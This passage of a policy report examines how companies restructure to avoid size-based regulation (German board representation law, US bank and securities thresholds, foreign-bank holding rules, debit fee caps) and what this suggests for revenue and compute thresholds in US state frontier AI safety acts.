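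The most detailed counts come from the Hans Böckler Foundation, which has close links to the trade unions and favours worker representation. *Erosion der Unternehmensmitbestimmung* (Sick 2024) reports a search by University of Jena researchers of company databases, accounts and press reports for companies with more than 2,000 employees in Germany at the end of 2022. They found 1,084, leaving out some groups that the law exempts, such as media companies. Of these, 656 had boards with equal numbers of worker and shareholder representatives, 256 legally avoided having such boards, and at least 172 broke the law by not having them. The companies without such boards employed about 2.45 million people.

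Compared with 2019, there were 139 more companies with over 2,000 employees, but only 18 more with equal boards. There were also 62 more that avoided the duty legally and 59 more that ignored it. The researchers may have missed some of these companies in 2019, but the difference is large. Sick argues that companies already used to worker representation tend to keep it, while growing companies arrange to stay outside the duty before they reach the threshold.

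The 256 legal avoiders used these routes:

| Route | Companies | Employees in Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Limited partnership run by a foreign company | 72 | 399,000 |
| European company (SE) | 68 | 300,000 |
| Limited partnership run by an SE | 35 | 179,000 |
| Limited partnership whose majority owners do not also control the partner that runs it | 25 | 159,000 |
| Limited partnership run by a foundation | 22 | 406,000 |
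| Cross-border merger | 8 | 25,000 |
| Foundation | 3 | 94,000 |
| Other, including foreign holding companies and branches | 23 | 162,000 |

The European company, or SE, is a legal form that the EU created for businesses working in several member states. German laws on worker representation on company boards do not apply to it. Instead, managers and employees negotiate representation when the SE is founded, and if they cannot agree, the existing level continues. Giesecke (2024) explains in *Mitbestimmungsvermeidung in der Europäischen Aktiengesellschaft* that this level then stays fixed in nearly all cases, however many people the company later hires. A firm with 400 employees and no worker directors can therefore become an SE, grow to 20,000 employees and still have none. At the end of 2022, only 19 of the 122 SEs and SE-run partnerships with more than 2,000 employees had boards with equal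 numbers of worker and shareholder representatives.

A company can avoid even the negotiation by using an SE founded without employees. German lawyers had generally thought that the negotiation must take place once such a shell becomes active. In May 2024, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that it need not if the SE employs people through subsidiaries, unless there is abuse. Giesecke adds that a group can place such a shell at its head and so displace an existing board that has worker members.

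The partnership routes work because the 1976 law covers a German limited partnership only if the partner that runs the business, which has unlimited liability, takes one of four legal forms. SEs, foreign companies and foundations are not among them. The German arm of the clothing retailer H&M became a partnership run by a Dutch company just as its works councils were trying to get worker directors. The company behind the delivery service Lieferando, with more than 10,000 employees in Germany, did the same in 2023 after a union announced that it would go to court. In both cases, the business and its ultimate owners stayed the same.

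Under another condition, the 1976 law covers a partnership only if the majority of its investors also hold a majority in the partner that runs it. Sick cites Würth, a maker of screws, in which five family foundations hold stakes but have no corporate links with one another. An AI developer's controlling stake could similarly be spread among several friendly holders, and the words "acting in concert" in New York and Illinois might cover that case.

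### Two ways of counting a group's employees

Germany's two laws on employee board representation count the employees of subsidiaries differently. Under the law with a 2,000-employee threshold, majority ownership is normally enough to add a subsidiary's employees to the parent's. Under the law with a 500-employee threshold, they count only if the parent has a formal contract giving it control or has legally integrated the subsidiary. A parent that owns every share but meets neither condition can leave them out.

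Sick estimates that this narrower rule keeps at least 750 companies outside the law on one-third representation. Many of them probably didn't plan this, since a parent company today seldom needs a control contract to run a subsidiary, but others clearly did. As its workforce approached 500, the payments company Wirecard replaced its control contracts with ones that only transferred profits. The parcel company DHL divided its delivery business into companies that each stayed below the threshold.

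Companies that avoid the threshold of 2,000 mostly do so by changing their legal form, and splitting of that kind does not appear among the main methods. The broader counting rule seems to have prevented avoidance through ordinary subsidiaries, and companies then looked for other gaps in the law. Companies near the two thresholds also differ in size and in how closely unions watch them, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the counting rule.

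The counts also do not measure intent. Sick classes a company as an avoider by the effect of its structure, and an SE has other uses for a business that operates in several countries. But 22 of the 68 SEs that avoid equal boards have nearly all their employees in Germany, and partnerships often replace the partner in charge shortly before reaching the threshold. The evidence of intent is fairly strong for these companies and weaker for the rest.

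Cost alone also does not easily explain why nearly a quarter of companies restructure to avoid worker representation. Böckler Impuls' *Besser mit Mitbestimmung* (2026) reports a review of 63 statistical studies of representation, in which 33 per cent found positive economic effects, 33 per cent none, 14 per cent mixed effects and 19 per cent negative ones. The review comes from the same foundation, and five of the six studies of stock-market value found that representation lowered it. Still, the overall results do not suggest a large enough burden to explain the restructuring. Sick writes that many owners fear for their autonomy, and families own two-thirds of the companies that avoid representation legally.

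Companies that ignore the law altogether face no serious sanctions. Some even reveal the breach in their annual reports by publishing targets for the share of women on their boards, which unlisted companies must set only if they are legally required to have worker representation. If employees go to court, the company can still switch to a legal form that the law doesn't cover. Sick argues that the legal gaps therefore encourage open violations too.

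German governments have known about these gaps for years without closing them. The coalition that took office in 2021 promised to count subsidiaries' employees towards the 500-employee threshold in more cases, and to stop SEs from locking in a complete absence of worker representation. A family-business foundation lobbied against both changes, according to Lobbyregister's *Unternehmerische Mitbestimmung nicht verschärfen* (2024). In March 2026, Böckler Impuls reported that the gaps and the lack of effective sanctions remained, and warned that a new EU-wide company form could make them worse.

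### What carries over to AI developers

The Japanese groups show that companies will split to save very little money if they can keep control. They typically saved about $15,000, less than half a per cent of sales at the threshold. An AI developer with $500 million in sales that avoided duties costing $20 million a year would save 4 per cent of sales, about nine times as large a share. But a Japanese parent could keep all the shares and the same manager, whereas an AI company has to give up control, and the Japanese data don't show how many groups would have split on those terms.

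The American acts have no equivalent of Germany's list of legal forms, so turning a developer into a partnership does not change its obligations. The acts also repeat the revenue test every year, which rules out the kind of freezing that an SE allows. The German experience is more worrying for "control", whose meaning the acts leave open. If a court or regulator reduced it to a formal test, such as more than half the votes or a particular kind of contract, lawyers could structure companies to avoid meeting it, as Wirecard's lawyers did.

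Young companies deserve the closest attention. In Germany, the companies that avoid the duty are often growing businesses that choose their structure before it applies to them, which is much cheaper for a start-up than reorganising is for an established company. An AI laboratory decides who will hold its voting rights and supply its computing power early on, when it has few customers and no duties as a large developer. Regulators who look only at companies near the $500 million threshold would see the resulting structure several years too late.

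False reporting by AI developers is likely to involve training compute, which outsiders can't observe, or the influence of a large shareholder. Both are easier to understate than sales. A developer with outside investors usually has audited accounts, so its sales are also harder to understate than a French headcount that nobody checks. New York's ownership filings raise a problem of proof much like the French one, because only companies that already accept that they are large have to file. The states can at least fine a developer that wrongly treats itself as small, whereas German companies that ignore the board laws face no serious sanctions.

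The sizes of these responses do not carry over to AI developers. French and Italian firms near a threshold often add only a few employees a year, so they give up far less by pausing their growth than a laboratory that doubles its sales every year would. The labour and tax studies also draw on hundreds or thousands of firms, most of which did nothing unusual. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so the amount of avoidance could depend on a single company's choice, which can't be predicted from an average response in Japan or France.

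## Evidence from financial regulation

Large banks resemble AI developers more closely than French manufacturers or Japanese trucking firms do. There are few of them, they employ expert lawyers, and regulators examine them regularly. Medium-sized banks near a size threshold have mostly put off crossing it for a few years, while much larger groups have kept their business and changed the legal entity that holds it.

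### Banks approaching $10 billion

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 sorts American banks by total assets. *Fear of $10 Billion* (2016), published on Liberty Street Economics, the New York Fed's research blog, lists what changes when a bank passes $10 billion. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a regulator the act created, begins to examine the bank, using a 924-page manual. A cap limits the fees the bank can collect on its customers' debit card payments. After four consecutive quarters above the threshold, the bank must also run yearly stress tests, which forecast its losses in a bad economy, and publish the results. At $50 billion, the act originally imposed stricter capital and liquidity rules and required a plan for winding the bank up if it failed.

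For their blog post, Donald Morgan and Bryan Yang collected every quarterly report in which a bank had between $9 billion and $11 billion in assets. In roughly the five years before Dodd-Frank, 48 per cent of these reports showed less than $10 billion. In the five years after, 77 per cent did. The ranges on either side, from $7 billion to $9 billion and from $11 billion to $13 billion, showed no such shift, so a general change in bank sizes is an unlikely explanation. The share of banks just below the threshold that crossed it and stayed above it for a year also fell, from 15 to 7 per cent. Morgan and Yang could find no systematic evidence at $50 billion or $250 billion, because only a handful of banks were near those thresholds.

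Limiting growth to stay below a size threshold also affects a bank's borrowers. Bouwman, Hu and Johnson (2018), in *Differential bank behaviors around the Dodd–Frank Act size thresholds*, found that banks just below a threshold grew their assets and loans more slowly and charged higher rates on commercial loans.

Few banks that approach the $10 billion threshold stay below it for long. In *Accounting-based thresholds and growth decisions in the banking industry*, Ballew, Iselin and Nicoletti (2022) followed 93 banks that had reached at least $8 billion before 2015, and only three were still below $10 billion at the end of 2016. Banks slowed their growth near the threshold, mainly by taking in fewer new deposits, and then crossed it by buying another bank. Buying a bank is a sensible response to a notch because it lets the buyer spread the cost of the extra rules over a much larger business.

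Crossing a size threshold in one jump could itself add risk. After Dodd-Frank, banks that used acquisitions to cross faster bought larger and riskier targets, and also paid more for them, according to *Bright Lines* (Nicoletti, Iselin and Ballew). An AI laboratory nearing $500 million in sales might likewise delay a few contracts and then sell itself to a large company, which would immediately make it a large developer. An exemption meant to protect small companies could therefore lead to their being acquired sooner.

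Banks did not split into several institutions of $9 billion each, as the Japanese groups might have done. Ballew and colleagues explain that the $10 billion test applies to the whole group under a bank holding company (a company that owns one or more banks), so splitting would not help a group avoid it.

### Estimating costs from what banks give up

Alvero, Ando and Xiao (2022), in *Watch What They Do, Not What They Say*, used the bunching to estimate what the extra duties cost banks. They assumed that without these duties, bank sizes would follow a power law, a steeply falling curve that fits pre-2010 data. They then looked for the cost that best reproduced the excess of banks below each threshold. They estimate that a bank that would naturally have about $11 billion in assets is indifferent between staying below the threshold and crossing it.

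In their model, holding back costs a bank very little. A bank that needs less money can pay its depositors a lower rate, so it earns more on each dollar it lends. If g is the bank's natural size divided by the threshold, a bank that stays at the threshold keeps this share of its profit:

(1 + ln g) / g

A bank with a natural size of $11 billion (g = 1.1) would keep 99.57 per cent of its profit if it gave up a billion dollars of assets to stay at $10 billion. In the full estimate, the duties starting at $10 billion cost 0.41 per cent of annual profit, and those starting at $50 billion cost another 0.11 per cent. Bank profits average 1.6 per cent of assets, so the duties cost a $10 billion bank about $660,000 a year and a $50 billion bank $4.16 million, enough to pay 52 compliance officers.

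Banks themselves estimate a much higher cost, between 1.8 and 9.9 per cent of profits in surveys that Alvero and colleagues collected. The researchers suspect that banks inflate their answers to win lighter rules.

The low estimate, however, relies heavily on the assumption about deposits. If a bank instead earned the same on every dollar, like the AI laboratory in the earlier calculation, staying at $10 billion rather than $11 billion would cost it 9 per cent of its profit. The same bunching would then imply that the duties also cost 9 per cent, close to the highest survey estimate. The evidence on which assumption is better is mixed. The higher loan rates that Bouwman and colleagues found fit the model, because they widen a bank's margin. But the model also predicts that banks that hold back their growth will earn a higher return on their assets, and Ballew and colleagues found a lower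 one. The true cost may well be above 0.41 per cent.

Alvero and colleagues also compared legal, auditing, data-processing and staff expenses at banks above and below $10 billion, and found almost no increase from the new duties. They don't conclude that the duties cost nothing, because banks partly choose which side of the threshold to be on, and some costs, such as having to hold more capital, never appear as an expense. A state that tried to measure the cost of the Illinois audit by comparing developers on either side of $500 million would face the same problems.

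Banks reacted when the thresholds moved. After Congress relaxed some of the rules in 2018, the estimated cost fell by about half at the $10 billion threshold and almost disappeared at the $50 billion threshold. Alvero and colleagues attribute some of the remaining bunching at $10 billion to the debit-fee cap, which Congress left in place.

In 2019, regulators replaced the $50 billion threshold with thresholds at $100 billion, $250 billion and $700 billion. The Cleveland Fed's *The Effect of Size Thresholds on Large Banks* (2026) examines bank sizes from 2016 to 2023 and finds that banks bunched less just below $50 billion after the change and began to bunch just below $100 billion. The bunching was fainter below $250 billion, where the rules mostly make existing duties stricter or more frequent instead of adding new ones. The thresholds did not stop banks from growing. Five banks crossed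 $100 billion after the change, compared with four before, and the rate at which banks grew past $50 billion roughly doubled. The crossings are few and come from a period of high inflation and pandemic savings, so they are weaker evidence than the bunching.

On this evidence, replacing the AI acts' single threshold at $500 million with several that each add fewer duties would give a company less reason to stay just below any one of them. However, a company that could avoid every threshold by restructuring would still weigh the cost of restructuring against the full set of duties.

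### Thresholds for listed companies

US securities law has a requirement that more closely resembles the Illinois audit. Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires listed companies to assess their internal financial controls and larger ones to have an outside auditor check that assessment. Companies with a public float below $75 million could at first delay compliance, and Congress later permanently exempted them from the auditor's check. Public float is the market value of the shares that outsiders hold, so a company can reduce it without shrinking its business.

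In *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation*, Gao, Wu and Zimmerman (2009) found that some companies acted to stay below the threshold. They invested less, paid out more cash to shareholders and reduced the number of shares held by outsiders. They also disclosed more bad news and reported lower earnings, which would keep the share price down. Only the lower investment limits the growth of the business, while the other steps change the number used to measure a company's size under the law.

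Companies can also adjust their revenue, though less easily than their public float. A laboratory that sells its model through a larger company's cloud service might arrange for that company to record customers' payments as its own revenue, so that the laboratory records only a smaller fee. The AI acts use the term "gross revenue" but don't specify which company's revenue such payments are.

*The Effect of SOX Section 404* (Iliev, 2010) compared companies on either side of the $75 million threshold to measure how the duty affected those that had to comply. The duty made their reported earnings more cautious, as Congress had intended, but it also imposed costs and, on balance, reduced the market value of small companies. Market value is a reasonable test of a rule meant to protect shareholders, but it would be a poor test of an AI safety audit, because the audit's benefits go mainly to people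 who own no shares in the developer.

There was no bunching below $75 million before the act. Modest bunching appeared afterwards, mostly in the years up to 2009, and there was almost none from 2010 to 2015.

The estimated costs of such rules are nevertheless much higher for listed companies than for banks. *Regulatory costs of being public* (Ewens, Xiao and Xu, 2024) studies bunching at three public-float thresholds. A 2022 draft by Ewens and colleagues estimated the total cost of a wider range of disclosure and governance rules at 4.1 per cent of the median listed company's market value. Listed companies are often small, and an audit has a large fixed cost, which probably explains much of the difference from banks with $10 billion in assets.

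In the working-paper version, Ewens and colleagues also found that the rules affected private companies' decisions to go public more than listed companies' decisions to go private. The German companies that chose their legal form early behaved similarly. Even so, the US rules explained only a small part of the long decline in the number of US listed companies.

### Barclays, Deutsche Bank and the foreign-bank rule

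Before Dodd-Frank, a foreign bank's American holding company could rely on its parent's capital instead of holding enough of its own. The act ended this but gave several years' notice. Barclays and Deutsche Bank each had a large American trading business under a holding company that also owned a much smaller bank. Only a company that controls a bank counts as a bank holding company, so each could escape the new capital requirement by moving the bank elsewhere in the group.

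Barclays gave up its US bank holding company status in 2010, and Deutsche Bank did the same in early 2012. Deutsche Bank's US holding company, Taunus, had $355 billion in assets at the end of 2011, according to *The new US intermediate holding companies* (2018), an analysis by Lawrence Kreicher and Robert McCauley for the Bank for International Settlements. Giving up the status did not in itself make the trading business smaller or safer, but it lowered the amount of capital that American regulators could require.

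The Federal Reserve responded by requiring foreign banks with $50 billion or more in American assets outside their branches to place all their American subsidiaries under a single intermediate holding company by 1 July 2016. That company had to meet American capital and stress-test requirements whether or not it owned a bank. Deutsche Bank's new holding company reported $203 billion in assets in September 2016, far less than Taunus had held.

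Some banks avoided the rule by shrinking below $50 billion. The Federal Reserve had listed 17 foreign banks that might need a holding company, and five ended up without one. Royal Bank of Scotland had already promised its main owner, the British government, that it would shrink. Société Générale is a clearer case of avoidance, since it went from above $50 billion at the end of June 2015 to below it by the end of the year.

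The rule's larger gap was that it left out branches, which are part of the foreign bank itself rather than separate companies like subsidiaries. Branches must meet some American liquidity and risk-management standards, but not the capital and stress-test rules that apply to the new holding companies. A bank could therefore lower its American requirements by recording a loan or a trade in its New York branch instead of its New York subsidiary.

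Kreicher and McCauley compared banks that had to create a holding company with banks that already had one and so had less to change:

| Measure | Banks with new holding companies | Banks with existing holding companies |
|---|---|---|
| Total assets of the holding companies, September 2016 to September 2017 | Down about 10%, or $100 billion | Unchanged at $1.3 trillion |
| Assets of American branches, end of 2015 to September 2017 | Up 16% | Up 6% |
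| Share of claims on Americans booked internationally, mostly offshore, 2014 to September 2017 (all banks from the same home countries) | From 24% to 33% | From 43% to 45% |

If the first group's branches had grown only as fast as the second group's, they would have held $58 billion less. The comparison is imperfect because the banks with existing holding companies did more ordinary lending and less trading, and the two kinds of business may have grown at different rates for other reasons.

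Paligorova and Temesvary (2021), in *Foreign banks' asset reallocation*, tested the same idea with quarterly regulatory reports on 14 banks from late 2014 to early 2018. Compared with banks that already had a holding company, those that had to create one increased their branch assets by about 27 per cent and reduced their other American assets by about 20 per cent. The second figure is only weakly statistically significant, as one would expect from so few banks. Both results held without two banks that had avoided the rule altogether.

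Some of the risk in the subsidiaries therefore disappeared, and some moved to branches and offshore offices, which American regulators oversee less. Neither analysis follows individual loans or trades, so the proportions are uncertain. The Federal Reserve could have closed this gap when it revised its rules for foreign banks, but it put off deciding whether to apply new capital and liquidity rules to branches, as GlobalCapital's *Fed dodges branch question with new foreign bank rules* reports.

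The European Union's version of the rule differs in that it counts branch assets towards its €40 billion threshold, as a legal summary on JD Supra explains, so a bank can't get below the threshold by moving business from subsidiaries to branches. But the rule doesn't require a bank to move its branches under the holding company, so a bank above the threshold can still keep business in branches outside the holding company.

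The AI acts add up revenue across affiliates, an approach similar to the European rule's. They don't do this for computing power, so in that respect they are closer to the American rule.

The foreign banks also moved early. Paligorova and Temesvary date the start of the shift to the end of 2015, half a year before the deadline, and some banks had begun to reduce their subsidiaries' assets before that. A state that wants to know whether companies are restructuring to avoid the Illinois audit should therefore look at 2026 and 2027, because it would miss much of the restructuring if it waited for the first audits in 2028.

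Regulators sometimes allow a corporate group to divide. In 2018 the Federal Reserve let Deutsche Bank set up a second American holding company for its asset management business after finding that the arrangement still met the rule's goals (A&O Shearman, *US Federal Reserve Board Approves Request to Establish Second Intermediate Holding Company*, 2018). Deutsche Bank had to request approval first, whereas an AI developer can reorganise without telling any of the three states.

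### Zions and GE Capital

Zions, a regional bank based in Utah with more than $60 billion in assets, eliminated its holding company in 2018 by merging it into the bank. The Federal Reserve supervises holding companies, so the merger removed a layer of supervision. Because Dodd-Frank has a rule against escaping supervision by shedding a bank, Zions first obtained a decision from the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a panel of federal regulators, that it need not remain under Federal Reserve supervision as a systemically important company.

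The merger changed Zions's legal classification but left its risk about the same. Zions had the same loans and depositors as before, and the national bank regulator continued to examine it. The change was fairly harmless because the holding company had owned little besides the bank, and two agencies had been checking much the same business. By contrast, a developer that leaves the large category under the AI acts has no second safety regulator that would continue to oversee it.

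GE Capital, the finance arm of the manufacturer General Electric, had to change much more. The council designated it in 2013 as a company whose failure could threaten the financial system, which placed it under Federal Reserve supervision. In 2015 General Electric announced that it would sell most of the business. By June 2016, when the council lifted the designation, GE Capital had cut its assets by more than half, and it relied far less on short-term borrowing and no longer owned an American bank.

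Risk did fall at GE Capital, because it now depended much less on short-term lenders, who can refuse to renew their loans in a crisis. Some of the risk moved to the buyers, which included the bank Wells Fargo. General Electric also had commercial reasons to sell, so the designation doesn't fully explain the sales.

The sale of a loan book is a poor guide to the sale of an AI model. Spreading loans among several owners makes them less likely to bring down one large borrower that everyone depends on. Selling a model doesn't make it less dangerous, and the seller may keep a copy. An AI developer could reduce risk as GE Capital did only by giving up the dangerous capability or securing it better, and neither would change the developer's category under the present acts.

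### Risky loans outside the banks

Business can also leave regulated firms without any of them restructuring. In 2013, American bank regulators issued guidance on leveraged loans, which are loans to companies that already have a lot of debt, and they clarified it in 2014. Kim, Plosser and Santos of the New York Fed studied the results, and Gelinas (2017) summarises their findings in *Reforming Obama-Era Financial Regulation*, a report for the Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank. After the clarification, large banks' average monthly leveraged lending fell from $25.1 billion to $19.4 billion, while nonbank lenders' rose from $1.5 billion to $2.8 billion.

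On these figures, most of the risk did not move to less regulated lenders, although Gelinas stresses the shift. Banks cut their lending by $5.7 billion a month, while other lenders added $1.3 billion, less than a quarter of that amount. However, the banks' own exposure fell by less than these cuts suggest, because the other lenders borrowed from banks to make leveraged loans. This borrowing rose from $8.9 billion in the two years before the guidance to $20.2 billion after the clarification. Similarly, a large company that paid for a small laboratory's training run would keep its money in the activity but might avoid the duties.

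### Debit cards from small banks

The cap on debit card fees, known as the Durbin Amendment, provides the best available example of large companies using small, exempt suppliers. When a customer pays by debit card, the bank that issued the card collects a fee, which the shop ends up paying. The cap limits this fee to 21 cents plus 0.05 per cent of the purchase, with a further cent for some banks. Gelinas reports that the average fee on a typical $38 purchase was 44 cents before the cap and is about 24 cents under it.

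A bank is exempt if it and its affiliates together have less than $10 billion in assets, and the AI acts use almost the same wording. Financial technology firms still benefit from the exemption without owning a bank. The firm runs an app and finds the customers, while a small partner bank holds their deposits, issues the cards and shares the fees with the firm. Because the firm neither issues the cards nor controls the bank, its size doesn't affect the exemption.

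If one of these firms' deposits would push a partner bank past $10 billion, the firm can spread them among several banks. The International Center for Law & Economics (2026), a think tank that opposes the cap, points out that a single bank serving the same customers would be subject to the cap. It calls this regulatory arbitrage, meaning that the arrangement exists because of the law rather than because it is efficient, but grants that it has produced low-fee accounts for people whom ordinary banks had priced out.

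The exemption is worth enough money to explain the effort. Suppose an app's customers make a billion purchases of average size a year, and an exempt bank still earns the old fee of 44 cents on each. The exemption is then worth 20 cents a purchase, or $200 million a year, which the app and its partner banks can share.

Large banks recovered most of their losses from their customers. Kay, Manuszak and Vojtech, whose study Gelinas summarises, estimate that the cap cost the affected banks $4.1 billion a year, or 28 per cent of their debit-fee revenue, and that they recovered about 90 per cent of this loss by raising account fees. Liberty Street Economics cites a much higher estimate, a loss of $10 billion a year even after such increases. That is hard to reconcile with the first study, in which the banks earned $14.6 billion from debit fees in 2010, because the cap only roughly halved the fee.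 Either way, higher account fees at large banks would have made the apps' cheap accounts more attractive.

The partnerships mainly shift money from shops to the app, its partner banks and its customers, because shops pay more than they would if those customers used a large bank. The cap was never a safety rule, so avoiding it doesn't directly make the banking system more dangerous. But the arrangement adds a different risk, because the company that deals with the customers doesn't hold their money. When Synapse, a firm that kept records for apps and their partner banks, went bankrupt in 2024, many customers could not access their savings for months.

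A retailer with $40 billion in sales that uses a small laboratory's frontier model is in much the same position as the app, because the legal obligations depend on the supplier's size, not the customer's. The Congressional Research Service's *Over the Line* says simple asset thresholds leave little opportunity for regulatory arbitrage. That is fair as far as a bank's own size is concerned, which regulators can check every quarter, but they can't tell from a small bank's assets that it is working for a much larger company.

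The supplier's exemption is more serious in the AI case because it frees a small laboratory from the main safety duties. A partner bank is exempt from the fee cap, but examiners still visit it and it must still hold capital against losses.

The size limit partly restrains both arrangements. As an app grows, its deposits push each partner bank towards $10 billion, and as a retailer uses a model more, its payments push the laboratory towards $500 million. The app can then sign up another bank, of which there are thousands, but the retailer would need another small laboratory with a frontier model, and there may not be one. This restraint disappears if the retailer buys the model outright or downloads published parameters, because its use of the model then adds nothing to the laboratory's revenue.

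The incentive is also weaker for AI. Every purchase on an exempt card earns the app and its partners more, so their gain grows with the business, whereas the saving from avoiding a framework and an audit is roughly fixed. Few retailers would choose an inferior model to save a supplier $20 million a year. They are more likely to choose a small laboratory because its model is cheap or suits their needs, in which case the safety duties would not apply even though nobody had set out to avoid them.

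## Evidence from AI companies' own deals and structures

As of early December 2026, no published account appears to document an AI developer restructuring to avoid a frontier safety law. That is weak evidence that developers won't restructure, because California's SB 53 has applied for only eleven months and the New York and Illinois acts take effect in January 2027. The Illinois audit requirement, probably the duty most worth avoiding, is more than a year away. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, lists which companies to cover among the decisions that will shape California's policy for years, but its summary doesn't mention restructuring.

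A company that restructured to escape size-based safety obligations would be unlikely to say so. It could say it spun off a unit to raise money or focus the business, and that might also be true. The deals AI companies have made for other reasons are therefore the best available guide to which structures are practical and what they cost.

### Licence-and-hire deals

In a licence-and-hire deal, a large company pays a start-up for a licence to its technology and hires its founders and many of its staff, but doesn't buy the start-up. Microsoft made such a deal in March 2024 with Inflection, a chatbot developer, for a reported $650 million. Amazon made a similar deal that June with Adept, which built AI agents, and Google made one in August with Character.AI for a reported $2.7 billion. In December 2025 the chipmaker Nvidia licensed the technology of Groq, a smaller chip designer, and hired its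 founder in a deal reportedly worth $20 billion.

None of these deals took a frontier developer out of a safety law. They moved people and technology into companies with sales far above $500 million, the opposite of what a company avoiding the size threshold would want. The start-ups left behind were also not close to the compute threshold. Groq designs chips, and Epoch AI, a non-profit that estimates how much computing power developers use, has no models from Adept or Character.AI on its list of the largest to mid-2025. It estimates that Inflection-2 used 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold.

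The deals may have helped the buyers avoid merger law, which often requires a company to notify an authority and wait before it completes a takeover. But the buyers also had ordinary commercial reasons for them. A buyer that mainly wants a research team can have it at work within days, without taking on the rest of the company. Both advantages favour the same structure, so it's impossible to tell from the structure alone which mattered more.

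Competition authorities in Europe treated the Inflection deal as a merger even though it wasn't structured as one. In September 2024 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority decided that hiring Inflection's team and licensing the company's technology together amounted to a merger, then cleared it because Inflection was a weak competitor. The European Commission also considered the deal a merger, but Inflection's sales were too low for the Commission to review it. Seven EU countries had asked the Commission to review it anyway, but they withdrew their requests after the EU's Court of Justice ruled that national authorities can't refer deals they have no power to review themselves.

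Germany's competition authority had a second test, based on the deal's price instead of the target's sales. The price was high enough, but the authority concluded that it could not intervene because Inflection did too little business in Germany.

The EU outcome is the closest parallel to the state AI acts, because a revenue threshold stopped a regulator that had already decided the substance of the case. Inflection had very few sales but was worth hundreds of millions of dollars to Microsoft. A frontier laboratory could easily be in the same position.

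American authorities have moved more slowly. Press reports in 2024 and 2025 described Federal Trade Commission inquiries into the Microsoft and Amazon deals and a Justice Department inquiry into Google's, but by January 2026 neither agency had sued to undo any of the deals. That month the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said the commission would look at whether companies were using such deals to escape merger review. A state attorney general investigating an AI company's structure would face the same problem of proving the company's intent, unless the law made it irrelevant.

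### Minority stakes

Large companies have also invested heavily in AI developers without taking a majority of the votes. The table gives the last widely reported figures for four of these stakes, though later funding rounds may have changed them.

| Investor and company | Stake | Rights and ties |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft in OpenAI | About 27% (October 2025) | Rights to use OpenAI's models and products until 2032; OpenAI's non-profit foundation appoints the board |
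| Google in Anthropic | 14% (early 2025), with a cap of 15% | No votes, board seats or board observers |
| Amazon in Anthropic | Minority stake; $8 billion invested by the end of 2024 | Main cloud and training partner |
| Meta in Scale AI | 49% (June 2025), for $14.3 billion | No votes; Scale's chief executive moved to Meta |

None of these stakes affects whether a developer counts as large today. China Money Network's *Chinese AI Models Lag Behind U.S. Rivals in Revenue* (2026) reports estimates by the research firm Rhodium Group of annualised revenue: $65 billion for Anthropic and $40 billion for OpenAI. On these estimates, both companies far exceed the $500 million threshold without counting any affiliate's revenue. Scale prepares training data and is not known as a frontier developer.

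The terms matter more as a model for investments in laboratories with low revenue. Google's stake in Anthropic gave it no votes or board seat, and the UK authority found in November 2024 that Google hadn't gained even "material influence", a lesser power than control. The authority never had to decide that question for Amazon, because Anthropic's UK sales were too low for a review. In March 2025 it concluded that Microsoft had material influence over OpenAI but didn't control its commercial policy, although Microsoft had invested about $13 billion and supplied much of OpenAI's computing power. If a state claimed that a parent company controlled a developer, the company could cite the Microsoft decision, though a court might well read "control" differently in an AI act.

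Contracts can give an investor influence beyond its voting rights. A January 2025 Federal Trade Commission staff report on Microsoft, Amazon and Google's partnerships with AI developers found that the cloud companies had obtained some consultation, control and exclusivity rights. The developers had also committed to spend a large part of the investment on their investors' cloud services. The report didn't decide whether any of this broke the law.

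Meta's purchase of 49 per cent of Scale looks the most like a response to a threshold, since it stopped one percentage point short of half the company. The shares were nonvoting, and American merger notification rules generally don't apply to purchases of such shares, so Meta also avoided the usual waiting period. But there was also a commercial reason to keep Scale separate, because it worked for Meta's competitors, who would not want Meta to learn what they were training their models on. Scale's formal independence didn't reassure them much, and Google and OpenAI soon moved to reduce or end their work with it.

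### Data centres with other owners

Developers routinely use computing power that another company owns. In October 2025 Meta formed a joint venture with funds managed by Blue Owl, an investment firm, to build its Hyperion data centre in Louisiana for about $27 billion. The funds own 80 per cent of the venture and Meta owns the rest. Meta rents the buildings on leases with initial terms of four years, and has guaranteed part of the buildings' value for the first sixteen years in case it leaves.

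The Blue Owl venture has no effect on Meta's obligations under the state acts, which depend on who trains a model, not who owns the data centre. The motive was probably financial, because the venture gave Meta the use of a data centre while outside investors provided most of the money. Data centre spending now uses up nearly all the cash that even the richest technology companies earn. According to Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing*, the combined free cash flow of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle fell from $191 billion in 2025 to $14 billion in the first half of 2026. They raised $163 billion from debt in those six months, compared with $90 billion in the whole of 2025.

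A developer doesn't need to own a data centre, or belong to a group that does, to train a frontier model. It can rent computing power, even from a competitor. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), which tracks who uses computing power rather than who owns it, reports that SpaceX rents capacity to Anthropic and Google. Epoch AI separately estimates that the five best-resourced laboratories together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Much of the rest serves other purposes, and a small laboratory can't rent all of it for a training run.

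This removes one practical obstacle for a company that wants to separate its frontier work. The new developer can rent chips from its former parent or from anyone else. Researchers and money are harder to separate.

### How many models pass the compute threshold

Staying small helps a developer under the acts only if it trains a model above 10^26 operations. The forecast that Crowell & Moring repeats, of about 30 such models by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, matches one in Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). Epoch first projected the compute used in the largest training run from spending on chips, computing speed per dollar and the length of the run. It then projected how many notable models developers would release each year, and assumed that their training compute, relative to the largest run, would be distributed roughly as it had been since 2010.

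The forecast dates from May 2025 and has a wide range.

| Scenario | Models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 | Models above 10^26 by 2030 | Models released in 2030 with more than a tenth of the largest run's compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | About 10 | 61 | 3 |
| Median | About 30 | 235 | 11 |
| Aggressive | About 80 | 528 | 56 |

In the median scenario, most of the models past the threshold in 2030 are well behind the leaders. This partly changes the case for the revenue test, which today exempts small companies at the frontier. By 2030 it would also exempt many small companies behind the frontier, as California's legislature said it wanted.

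Epoch counts models, not developers, and treats all versions built on one training run as a single model. For example, it counts DeepSeek's V3 and R1 as one model because DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further. So the number of models with their own legal obligations could be higher. Epoch also leaves out models that developers never announce.

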